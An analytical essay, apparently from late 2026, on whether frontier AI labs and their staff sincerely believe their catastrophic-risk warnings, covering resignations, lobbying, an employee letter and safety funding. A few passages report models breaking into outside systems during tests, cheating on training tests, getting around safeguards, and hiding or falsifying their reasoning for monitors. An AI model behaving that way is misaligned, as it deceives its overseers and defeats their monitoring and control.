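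Withholding a model means giving up sales, so it looks like a costly signal. It also protects the public from criminals who might misuse the model. But it does less to prevent loss of control, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during the companies' own tests, not through customer misuse. A lab that withholds its best model can also use it internally to speed up research on the next one, which recovers some of the lost income and may accelerate the race. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

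### The share sales and the leaked bill

Meanwhile, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed confidentially in June and was reportedly hoping for a valuation close to $2 trillion. OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion, though its plans had slipped towards 2027. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders said it might be impossible to reconcile the race for AI supremacy with the push for safety.

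A stock market listing adds to the pressure on Anthropic to avoid delays. Before it, managers could explain a delay privately to a few large investors, some of whom had chosen the company for its caution. Afterwards, anyone can sell shares within minutes of hearing about a six-week delay, and employees who own shares can see how much it cost them. The law slightly offsets this pressure, because a company can be sued for misleading investors about known dangers. To reduce that risk, lawyers advise companies to list every danger they can think of, so warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of sincerity.

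Anthropic's lobbying is a better test of whether its conduct matches its words. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company notes that it supported several state laws requiring AI developers to publish their safety practices, but argues that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need to do more. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

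Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found Anthropic's draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the main bill already before Congress. Because the draft would have displaced state laws, he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. He raised this doubt even though he also credits Anthropic with bold stands that hurt it considerably. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

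The drafting may have been imprecise, and a company that operates everywhere has an honest reason to prefer one national law to many state ones. The requirement to prove imminent danger in court is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's warnings. Anthropic argues for acting early because a dangerous model may behave well in tests and the evidence may arrive too late. In those circumstances, a government that had to prove imminent catastrophe would usually lose.

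OpenAI's record shows a similar mismatch. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. The following month, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to regulate general-purpose systems like its own more lightly. In 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety measures but no licence, arguing that such rules should be federal.

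The plan Amodei published in November 2026 would give the government much broader power to block training or a release than the leaked draft would have. The criticism in October may have changed Anthropic's position. The company may also have written the draft for a Congress it expected to pass very little, then asked for more once the midterm elections made stronger legislation seem possible.

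## What have employees who believe the warnings done about them?

A few employees of the frontier labs have resigned over the danger, more than a thousand have signed a letter about it, and most have stayed in their jobs. What individuals give up is often better evidence of sincerity than a company's record, because a person who quits and loses money has usually made the decision alone. When a lab delays a model, its lawyers, investors and security staff may each have had their own reason for wanting it.

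### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon worked at OpenAI from 2023 and then at Anthropic for a few months in 2026. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X and accused both companies of racing towards a superintelligence that improves itself.

He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as Nolan reports. In his view, Anthropic's staff do understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to act responsibly.

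According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If so, the labs' public warnings understate what their leaders believe, whereas the marketing theory predicts that they would exaggerate it. But Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) points out that nobody outside the labs can verify what executives say privately.

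Coxon left the industry rather than moving to a rival as earlier critics had done, according to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work. He thought preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026).

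Coxon also gave up money. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. Someone who only wanted attention could have stayed two more months, collected the first shares around the time Anthropic went public, and then written the same posts. Nobody has published what those shares would have been worth, and Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, which may have made the sacrifice easier to afford. He did not go easy on OpenAI, although that equity gave him a reason to.

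His account is better evidence of his own fear than of Anthropic's conduct. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later, and thought its fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive. His charge of irresponsibility therefore rests on the decision to race, which people outside the company can also judge. According to TechSpot, he moved to Anthropic in July, so he would have been there for only about two months. His job was also to make models more capable, so he had no special knowledge of how well the safety work was going.

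He did know what the company expected of its next models. In interviews published by New York magazine in October and summarised by the Chinese site Huxiu, he said the work had at first felt like any other mathematical research. By the time he left, he thought he might be frightened of the models the company was about to train or, if not those, the ones after them.

Some sceptics suspected a publicity campaign because, 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive that quoted him. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, replies that anyone leaving with a message arranges this kind of coverage with a newspaper. That seems right, and the planning doesn't help to show his motive, because a person who wanted fame and a person who thought everyone was in danger would both seek a large audience.

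### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, which paddo compares with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Sharma warned that the world was in peril and planned to study poetry, and PC Gamer joked that maybe his stock had just vested. Warnings from insiders in February hardly registered in the White House or Congress, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

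paddo thinks Coxon's warning spread so much further because people who still worked at the labs publicly confirmed it. This is plausible, though the Hugging Face breach had also made the subject much easier to take seriously than it was in February.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10 percent, which was his own estimate and not the company's. He considered the risk from current models low. He worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improve themselves, and did not think Anthropic was clearly on track to align one.

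Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to oversee what models are thinking, also replied in a personal capacity. He said that companies keep building AI systems because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less than Coxon. They still took some risk, since their employer was weeks away from selling shares to the public and praised its own safeguards in an official statement that week. But five days later Amodei, the chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, so supporting Coxon was not very dangerous, although neither man could be sure of that when he posted.

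They are better placed than Coxon to judge the danger. When the head of alignment says alignment is not on track, he is giving an unflattering account of his own department. A manager protecting his reputation would have said the work was hard but going well.

Joe Benton, who used to report to Hubinger, has also vouched for him. Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's posts and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that Hubinger is sincere about the 10 percent figure and had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich. Benton describes many other former colleagues as terrified.

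Marks's remark that more senior employees are generally more concerned is harder to interpret. Senior employees may know something that junior employees don't. But many of Anthropic's most senior people joined early, when the company was small and fear of AI was a main reason to work there, so they could be more worried than recent recruits without having seen any frightening evidence.

None of this makes Hubinger's 10 percent estimate accurate. In October 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return on the 22nd. They were clearly sincere, but their sacrifice didn't make the prophecy any more likely. Unlike Miller's followers, Hubinger has technical evidence about his subject, but his estimate goes well beyond that evidence. Other experts can examine the tests and the break-ins without knowing how frightened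 he is.

### The departures of 2024

Leike gave up less when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, because he joined Anthropic the same month. His resignation showed that he was unhappy with how OpenAI treated safety, but not that he thought people should stop building the technology, and he may never have thought so.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, which put his own equity at risk. The New York Times valued it at about $1.7 million, and he said it made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

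The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox that May. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have existed and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

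His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because he made it expecting to lose the money. OpenAI's terms also made it harder for outsiders to learn what former staff thought. Most people will leave quietly if speaking out would lose them $1.7 million, so an absence of complaints under such terms is poor evidence that former staff were satisfied.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Kokotajlo, published a letter asking the labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risk. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Six of the signers stayed anonymous, according to The Hill.

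Kokotajlo has since become one of the best-known forecasters of AI, so his resignation arguably helped his career, though he could hardly have counted on that in April 2024. Employees who resign after him know his example and can reasonably expect interviews, speaking invitations and offers from non-profits. A safety resignation is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of sincerity now than it was then, unless the person also gives up something that fame is unlikely to replace.

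### The letter of July 2026

Two years later, far more employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asked much less of them. Published on 28 July 2026, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These would include rules and agreements as well as technical tools, such as ways to check what another company or country is training. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

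News reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the first day's count, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 a day later. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* gives more than 1,290, and the programmer Simon Willison found 1,324 at the start of August. Another circulating figure, 1,171, must come from the first day or two.

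The names on the open letter included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's claim that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. OpenAI also issued a statement supporting the letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

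An OpenAI or Anthropic employee who signed the letter was agreeing with their boss. Signing was therefore safe and proves little about how worried the person is. Someone with a p(doom) of 2 percent could sensibly want the tools to exist. The letter is better evidence of how acceptable the concern had become inside the labs. When thirteen people signed an earlier letter in 2024 that criticised their employers, almost half hid their names.

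Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous. Some may have worked at Meta, whose chief executive opposes a coordinated slowdown, and others may have wanted to avoid attention. Signing anonymously carries almost no risk, but the wish for anonymity suggests that some signatories did not feel safe giving their names.

Seventy of the first signatories added a public comment, and some of these comments went further than the letter. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI put pressure on labs "to cut corners on safety", which is a more specific charge than anything in the letter.

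### David Robinson and the anonymous sources

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that OpenAI's culture was broken because the company hurried from launch to launch with too little time for care.

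An OpenAI safety employee who resigned objected mainly to the company's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted labs to run more like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

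Robinson probably gave up less money than Coxon, since most of his shares should have vested after so long at the company. He also got a good deal of attention, including interviews with Ezra Klein and with Simon (2026) for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), which discussed the Klein interview, had the question "Is This Our Reliable Narrator?" in its headline.

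His motives matter less than Coxon's because he mostly describes how OpenAI works, which others can check. His argument would be just as strong if a cynic had made it. OpenAI used the method he criticises in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, when it found problems, applied partial fixes and restarted its tests.

Far more employees have spoken only to journalists. In August, a source told Axios that the Hugging Face breach had changed how people at the labs thought about building larger models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees consider the strongest internal models too dangerous to release. Insiders disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed.

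The sources gave technical reasons for the fear. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating on the tests that labs use to train them, including by getting around safeguards. Researchers have relied on models to write out their reasoning so that a monitor can catch a bad plan early. But the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitor. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would eventually be able to trick them.

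Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, or had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models as well as what it releases. It added that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". In their replies, neither company disputed the sources' description of the models.

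Anonymous sources get no fame for speaking, which removes one selfish motive. They also don't have to publicly defend what they say, and readers can't tell whether a source runs a safety team or heard about the problem secondhand. Mills's two dozen sources were people "familiar with the internal debates", some of them outside the companies, so readers can't tell from them whether "many employees" means a tenth of the staff or half. Sources who work at the labs may be risking their jobs. In the autumn, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

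The report is most useful as a list of things for independent evaluators to test. If the strongest models write misleading reasoning for their monitors, outsiders with enough access should be able to find examples.

### Should they leave?

Yoshua Bengio thinks many of them should leave. On 8 October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects each company's claim that it alone would act responsibly.

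He made a similar mistake himself. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, which he calls motivated reasoning. He also has an interest in the outcome. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he says it lacks time and people.

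Bengio admits that employees have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. Benton, who left, sympathizes with the dilemma of safety researchers, who feel that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

The answer depends partly on the job. Someone like Coxon, who makes models more capable and thinks that their growing capability is the danger, has little reason to stay unless the replacement would be just as good. A safety researcher's departure has more complicated effects. Suppose that a lab has 100 safety staff, and 60 of them are worried enough to argue for delaying a dangerous model. Thirty of the 60 follow Bengio's advice. The lab fills their places, but because few worried people now apply, only six of the 30 newcomers would argue for a delay. The lab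 still has 100 safety staff, but only 36 who would speak up when it mattered. (These numbers are invented.)

The 30 who left might do more good elsewhere. Benton hopes to show at METR that independent checks are possible, and thinks political support for slowing down is unlikely while outsiders can't see what the labs are doing. If safety experts are scarce, 30 people leaving at once could also delay the lab's next release, which one person leaving would not do. Bengio's advice therefore makes more sense for a large group than for one person, but each employee has to decide without knowing what the others will do.

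Those who stay may also do less good than they expect. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, described an "effectiveness trap" in a 1968 essay about the Vietnam War, in which officials with doubts kept quiet on one issue to have more influence on the next, and never found the right moment to speak. The administration also kept a few official doubters, whose presence reassured everyone that it had heard the other side. Coxon described a similar pattern in remarks to Time magazine that Bengio quotes, saying that colleagues had accepted the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of things spiralling out of control.

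Some lab staff, including Hubinger and Marks, have spoken up. It is harder to find a case in which staff influence alone stopped a lab from doing something. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers asked for computing power the company had promised them and didn't get it. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, but only after their models had broken into other organisations. Worried staff may have helped bring about those pauses.

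Staying at an AI lab is weak evidence that an employee doesn't believe the warnings if nearly all believers would stay too, though critics sometimes conclude that people who stay can't really believe them. Suppose an outsider thinks a given employee is equally likely to believe the warnings or not, and that 5 percent of believers and 0.1 percent of non-believers would resign over safety in a year. A resignation over safety would then raise the chance that the employee is a believer from 50 to 98 percent. If the employee stayed, the chance would fall only to about 49 percent, because nearly everyone stays either way.

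The critics implicitly assume that almost any believer would leave. If 90 percent of believers would resign within the year, the chance that an employee who stayed believes the warnings would fall to about 9 percent. But a resignation rate that high is unlikely when believers disagree about whether leaving helps and are well paid to stay. Benton's account of frightened colleagues who keep working suggests a resignation rate much closer to 5 percent.

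Employees who believe the warnings may also stay for other reasons. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat had learned that Germany had given up trying, and he went home. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. When he asked colleagues why they stayed, the most common answer was scientific curiosity. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few worried about their careers.

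## How does outside scepticism affect which safety work is funded?

Outside scepticism probably no longer limits AI safety's total funding much, but it still affects which projects can get funded. Donations have grown so fast since 2024 that the largest funder has more trouble hiring grantmakers than finding money. Most of the money still comes from a few people who got rich in technology, so work they dislike, or would find it awkward to be linked with, can easily go unfunded.

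### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gives more to AI safety than any other private funder. Its main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed as much as in all of the previous year.

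The other figures in this table are rougher, and several are estimates from partial public information:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Promised grants, some spread over several years |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million, if the first half's pace continued | Money it directs, mostly on behalf of other donors |
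| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million | About $100 million | Includes work on the welfare of AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $29 million | $20 million to $40 million | AI only in 2025; all causes in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | Perhaps $250 million | Includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. It allocated about $34 million in 2025, of which roughly $5 million went to causes other than AI safety. Including a few smaller funders, donors gave AI safety about half a billion dollars in 2025, and the 2026 figures add up to more than $1.7 billion. Coefficient's share falls from about three-quarters in 2025 to just under three-fifths in 2026. These totals count some dollars twice because funders also give through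 one another.

Governments seem to fund less safety work than private donors do. Britain set up its institute for testing advanced AI with £100 million in 2023, and the US Congress gave the American one up to $10 million for 2024. Canada and Germany promised Bengio's LawZero more than $200 million, which is large by comparison. Private donors can now match such sums with a single grant, such as the $160 million Coefficient approved for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the British institute.

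All of this funding is tiny beside investment in AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026 (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), nearly 50 times what all the funders in the table expected to give that year. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic will spend the money over several years, some of it on its own safety work. But Coefficient's billion would cover about nine days of Anthropic's spending on computing at the rate Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter.

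Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) compares AI safety funding with climate funding instead. Donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate risk in 2023. Coefficient estimates that this was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million. That is as much as the funders above gave a year later, so the estimate must use a broader definition of safety.

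### How a poor reputation could steer the money

Suppose ten rich people each consider giving $10 million a year to AI safety, and seven decide against it because they don't want their colleagues to think they have joined a doomsday cult. The field loses $70 million a year and seven independent opinions about what is worth trying. If each donor has a 30 percent chance of backing a particular unusual project, the chance that at least one of ten will back it is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 percent. With three donors, it is 66 percent.

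The donors who remain also get all the scrutiny, so they have more reason to avoid a grant that would look bad in a newspaper. Applicants learn what gets rejected and stop proposing it, so after a few years it is hard to tell which projects are missing.

In an essay it wrote to attract other donors, Coefficient says it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to support, such as some conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy. The source of the money matters more in politics than in handing out malaria nets. A right-of-centre group is more persuasive when it has right-of-centre donors, as is a group working on European policy when it has European ones.

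This could help scepticism sustain itself, because the field's main donor is poorly placed to fund the groups that the sceptics who lead the US government are most likely to listen to.

When other donors stay away, a group can also lose more than those donors would have given. Many of Coefficient's grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. For example, a policy group might accept no more than half its budget from Good Ventures. If other donors offer $2 million, Good Ventures can add $2 million. If the other donors offer only half that because they find the cause hard to take seriously, Good Ventures can add only $1 million, and the group's budget falls from $4 million to $2 million.

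A foundation can turn down a grant for many reasons, so reputation may not be the cause of these gaps. The most direct evidence that it matters comes from Moskovitz, who wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 that he wanted to fund fewer areas because more information about his giving exposed him to more attacks. Around that time, Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on whether digital minds could be sentient and organisations close to the rationalist community.

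Oliver Habryka heads one of those organisations, which runs LessWrong. He has since started Lightcone Commons, a platform for donors. On its website, he complains that funders "aggressively police" the associations and reputations of the people they support because they care more about good publicity than about results. He is not a neutral critic, since he lost money to such a decision. The separation was not complete, however, because Moskovitz is among the first funders of the new platform, where outside evaluators recommend the grants.

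Other donors can fill some of the gaps. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic offer about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Coefficient says it can usually point other donors to projects 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the next grant Good Ventures would make. Coefficient is trying to attract these donors, and the figure is its own estimate. But the figure is roughly what one would expect if the biggest donor were avoiding certain kinds of work, since the best projects of those kinds would still be unfunded.

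### Other reasons why work goes unfunded

Ridicule no longer appears to be the main limit on the field. If it were, funders would have many more good applications than dollars, and several of them report nearly the opposite. Coefficient wrote in September 2026 that its main constraint was staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that the organisation has moved towards finding people to start projects that nobody has proposed, which takes far more staff time per dollar than reading applications. Coefficient closed an open call for proposals to make that shift. When its technical safety team tripled in size, the team's yearly grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million, with about the same estimated benefit per dollar.

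Applicants are scarce too. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see, such as policy advice in neglected countries or software to protect AI models from theft. Both posts were meant to recruit people, which was a reason to stress the shortages they describe, just as there was a reason to stress a lack of money in the essay seeking donors. The claims are still compatible, because Coefficient can have more money than it has time to spend well while the field would benefit from another donor who brings their own staff.

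Scepticism may be partly responsible for the shortage of people. A talented researcher who thinks a subject is fringe won't apply to work on it, and many academics thought AI safety was fringe until recently. This seems to be changing. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved $10 million to help him do so 12 days after the first conversation.

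Sometimes a funder doubts that a project will work. In May 2026 the safety researcher Dan Braun complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026) that jobs and funding in the field discourage ambitious research. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, asked which ambitious research Braun meant. Shlegeris was glad people had tried some ambitious research, but thought that reverse-engineering the inner workings of models had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people doing it could have done something more useful. Both men take the danger seriously, and outside opinion has little to do with their disagreement.

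Donors also care about other causes. Coefficient and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to global health programmes for 2026 to 2028, according to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026). About $1 billion of that is for 2026, roughly what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety that year. Moskovitz and Tuna have backed AI safety for a decade, so their spending as much on global health can't be a sign that they dismiss the risk. Someone who has never given to AI safety may likewise just prefer another cause.

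Coefficient's commitments rose about sixfold in two years as concern about existential risk became more respectable, but this doesn't show how much funding the field had previously lost to scepticism. AI was also improving quickly and making some of the field's donors richer. Coefficient itself attributes the growth to earlier forecasts of powerful AI and the need to prepare the field for new donors.

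### The renamed government institutes

Scepticism can affect public funding through politics. On 11 February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the institute's staff "have always focussed on", but his own department's press release called the change a "reset" (DSIT, 2025). In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks he meant. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the original institute was also supposed to study how humanity might lose control of a superintelligence.

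After it was renamed, the AI Security Institute kept studying how to prevent developers from losing control of highly intelligent systems. Within weeks, its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* described this research, some of it done by outsiders whom the institute pays. The trade association techUK (2025) lists alignment and control as one of three priorities in the institute's research agenda of May 2025. In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, with partners that included Anthropic. It still studies both alignment and control, and also tests whether models could copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.

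According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the renamed UK AI Safety Institute got a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, and would work with defence and cybersecurity bodies. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle said had never been central and which his department would handle elsewhere. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports objections to dropping the work on bias. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the closer ties with defence, arguing that frontier models have security flaws that could themselves endanger the country.

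People worried about discrimination therefore lost more from the British change than people worried about extinction, for whom it was mostly a change of wording. There is also no obvious sign of a budget cut, and the institute has over 100 technical staff.

The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre continued to test companies' models under voluntary agreements, but the department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also told to examine foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

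The word "demonstrable" is a better example of scepticism steering research than the British renaming. A tester can show today that a model helps with a cyberattack, but nobody can demonstrate a permanent loss of human control before it happens. An agency that follows the instruction strictly would study misuse first and might never get to the danger that worries Hinton and Bengio most. In practice the two dangers overlap, because a model able to break into computers for a criminal could also do so on its own.

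The American government still intervened after the change of name. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public only after a preview limited to "trusted partners". Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that the government had asked for this so that it could assess the model's abilities. It is less clear how much the centre itself now spends, and how much of that goes to studying loss of control. Elsewhere the subject remains respectable enough to appear on official lists, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing it.

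### Money from Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's listing could make all these totals look small. The company and its staff have promised to give away shares in several ways:

| Source | Approximate value | What could delay or prevent giving |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has set no timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | Most employees must wait until spring 2027 |
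| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53 billion | The company pays it in shares, so its value can fall |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80 percent of their shares | $112 billion | The founders can change their minds |

Canelakes collects these estimates, which use share prices between $83 and $95. Anthropic describes the founders' pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders also cannot sell some of their shares for up to a year. Even so, the employees' pledges and the match come to about $76 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide about $760 million a year, more than all the funders in the first table gave in 2025.

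Nobody knows whether a tenth will. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare are also hoping for a share. The Public Benefit Fund may contribute little to independent safety research. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company does its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It suggests that the fund might instead make large donations to traditional charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

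Some people in effective altruism worry more about what the new donors will choose to support. Someone who joined Anthropic probably believes that researchers can make superintelligence safe and that they need frontier models to do it. Such a person would naturally fund technical research like Anthropic's, and might sincerely see a campaign to halt AI development as mistaken. Employees who donate shares also have a financial reason not to support such a campaign, because its success would probably reduce the value of the shares they keep.

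Anthropic's staff don't all think alike, as public statements by Hubinger, Marks and Coxon show. The company has also given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, although this is political spending, separate from the charitable pledges. But Anthropic's business is compatible with safeguards in a way that it isn't with a permanent halt. It therefore matters more whether Anthropic's employees fund people who think the company should stop.

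The people who scrutinise AI companies may also come to depend on those companies' share prices. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the OpenAI breach and relies heavily on funding from Coefficient. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient with Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. The couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, which removes one conflict of interest, but how much the nonprofit can give away still depends on Anthropic's share price. Because Redwood was investigating Anthropic's main rival, the remaining conflict looks worse, whatever the quality of Redwood's work.

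Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list their shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the labs instead lost 80 percent of their value within two years. One respondent put the chance of that at 10 percent or more. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed, as the labs' employees are. Something similar happened in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed after many people had left other jobs for AI safety. Another respondent thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because money for safety would be less urgent if AI had stalled. That holds only if slow progress causes the crash. If investors left because of a price war or a recession, safety research could lose its funding while the danger stayed the same.

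### The complaint that the field has too much money

Many critics think people worried about extinction already have too much money. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, argues that the listing has enriched effective altruists who think they know better than everyone else where wealth should go. Shultz also objects to how they weigh lives against each other, citing a 2010 blog post in which Amodei, while choosing between charities, compared how bad it is for an adult to die with how bad it is for an infant to die.

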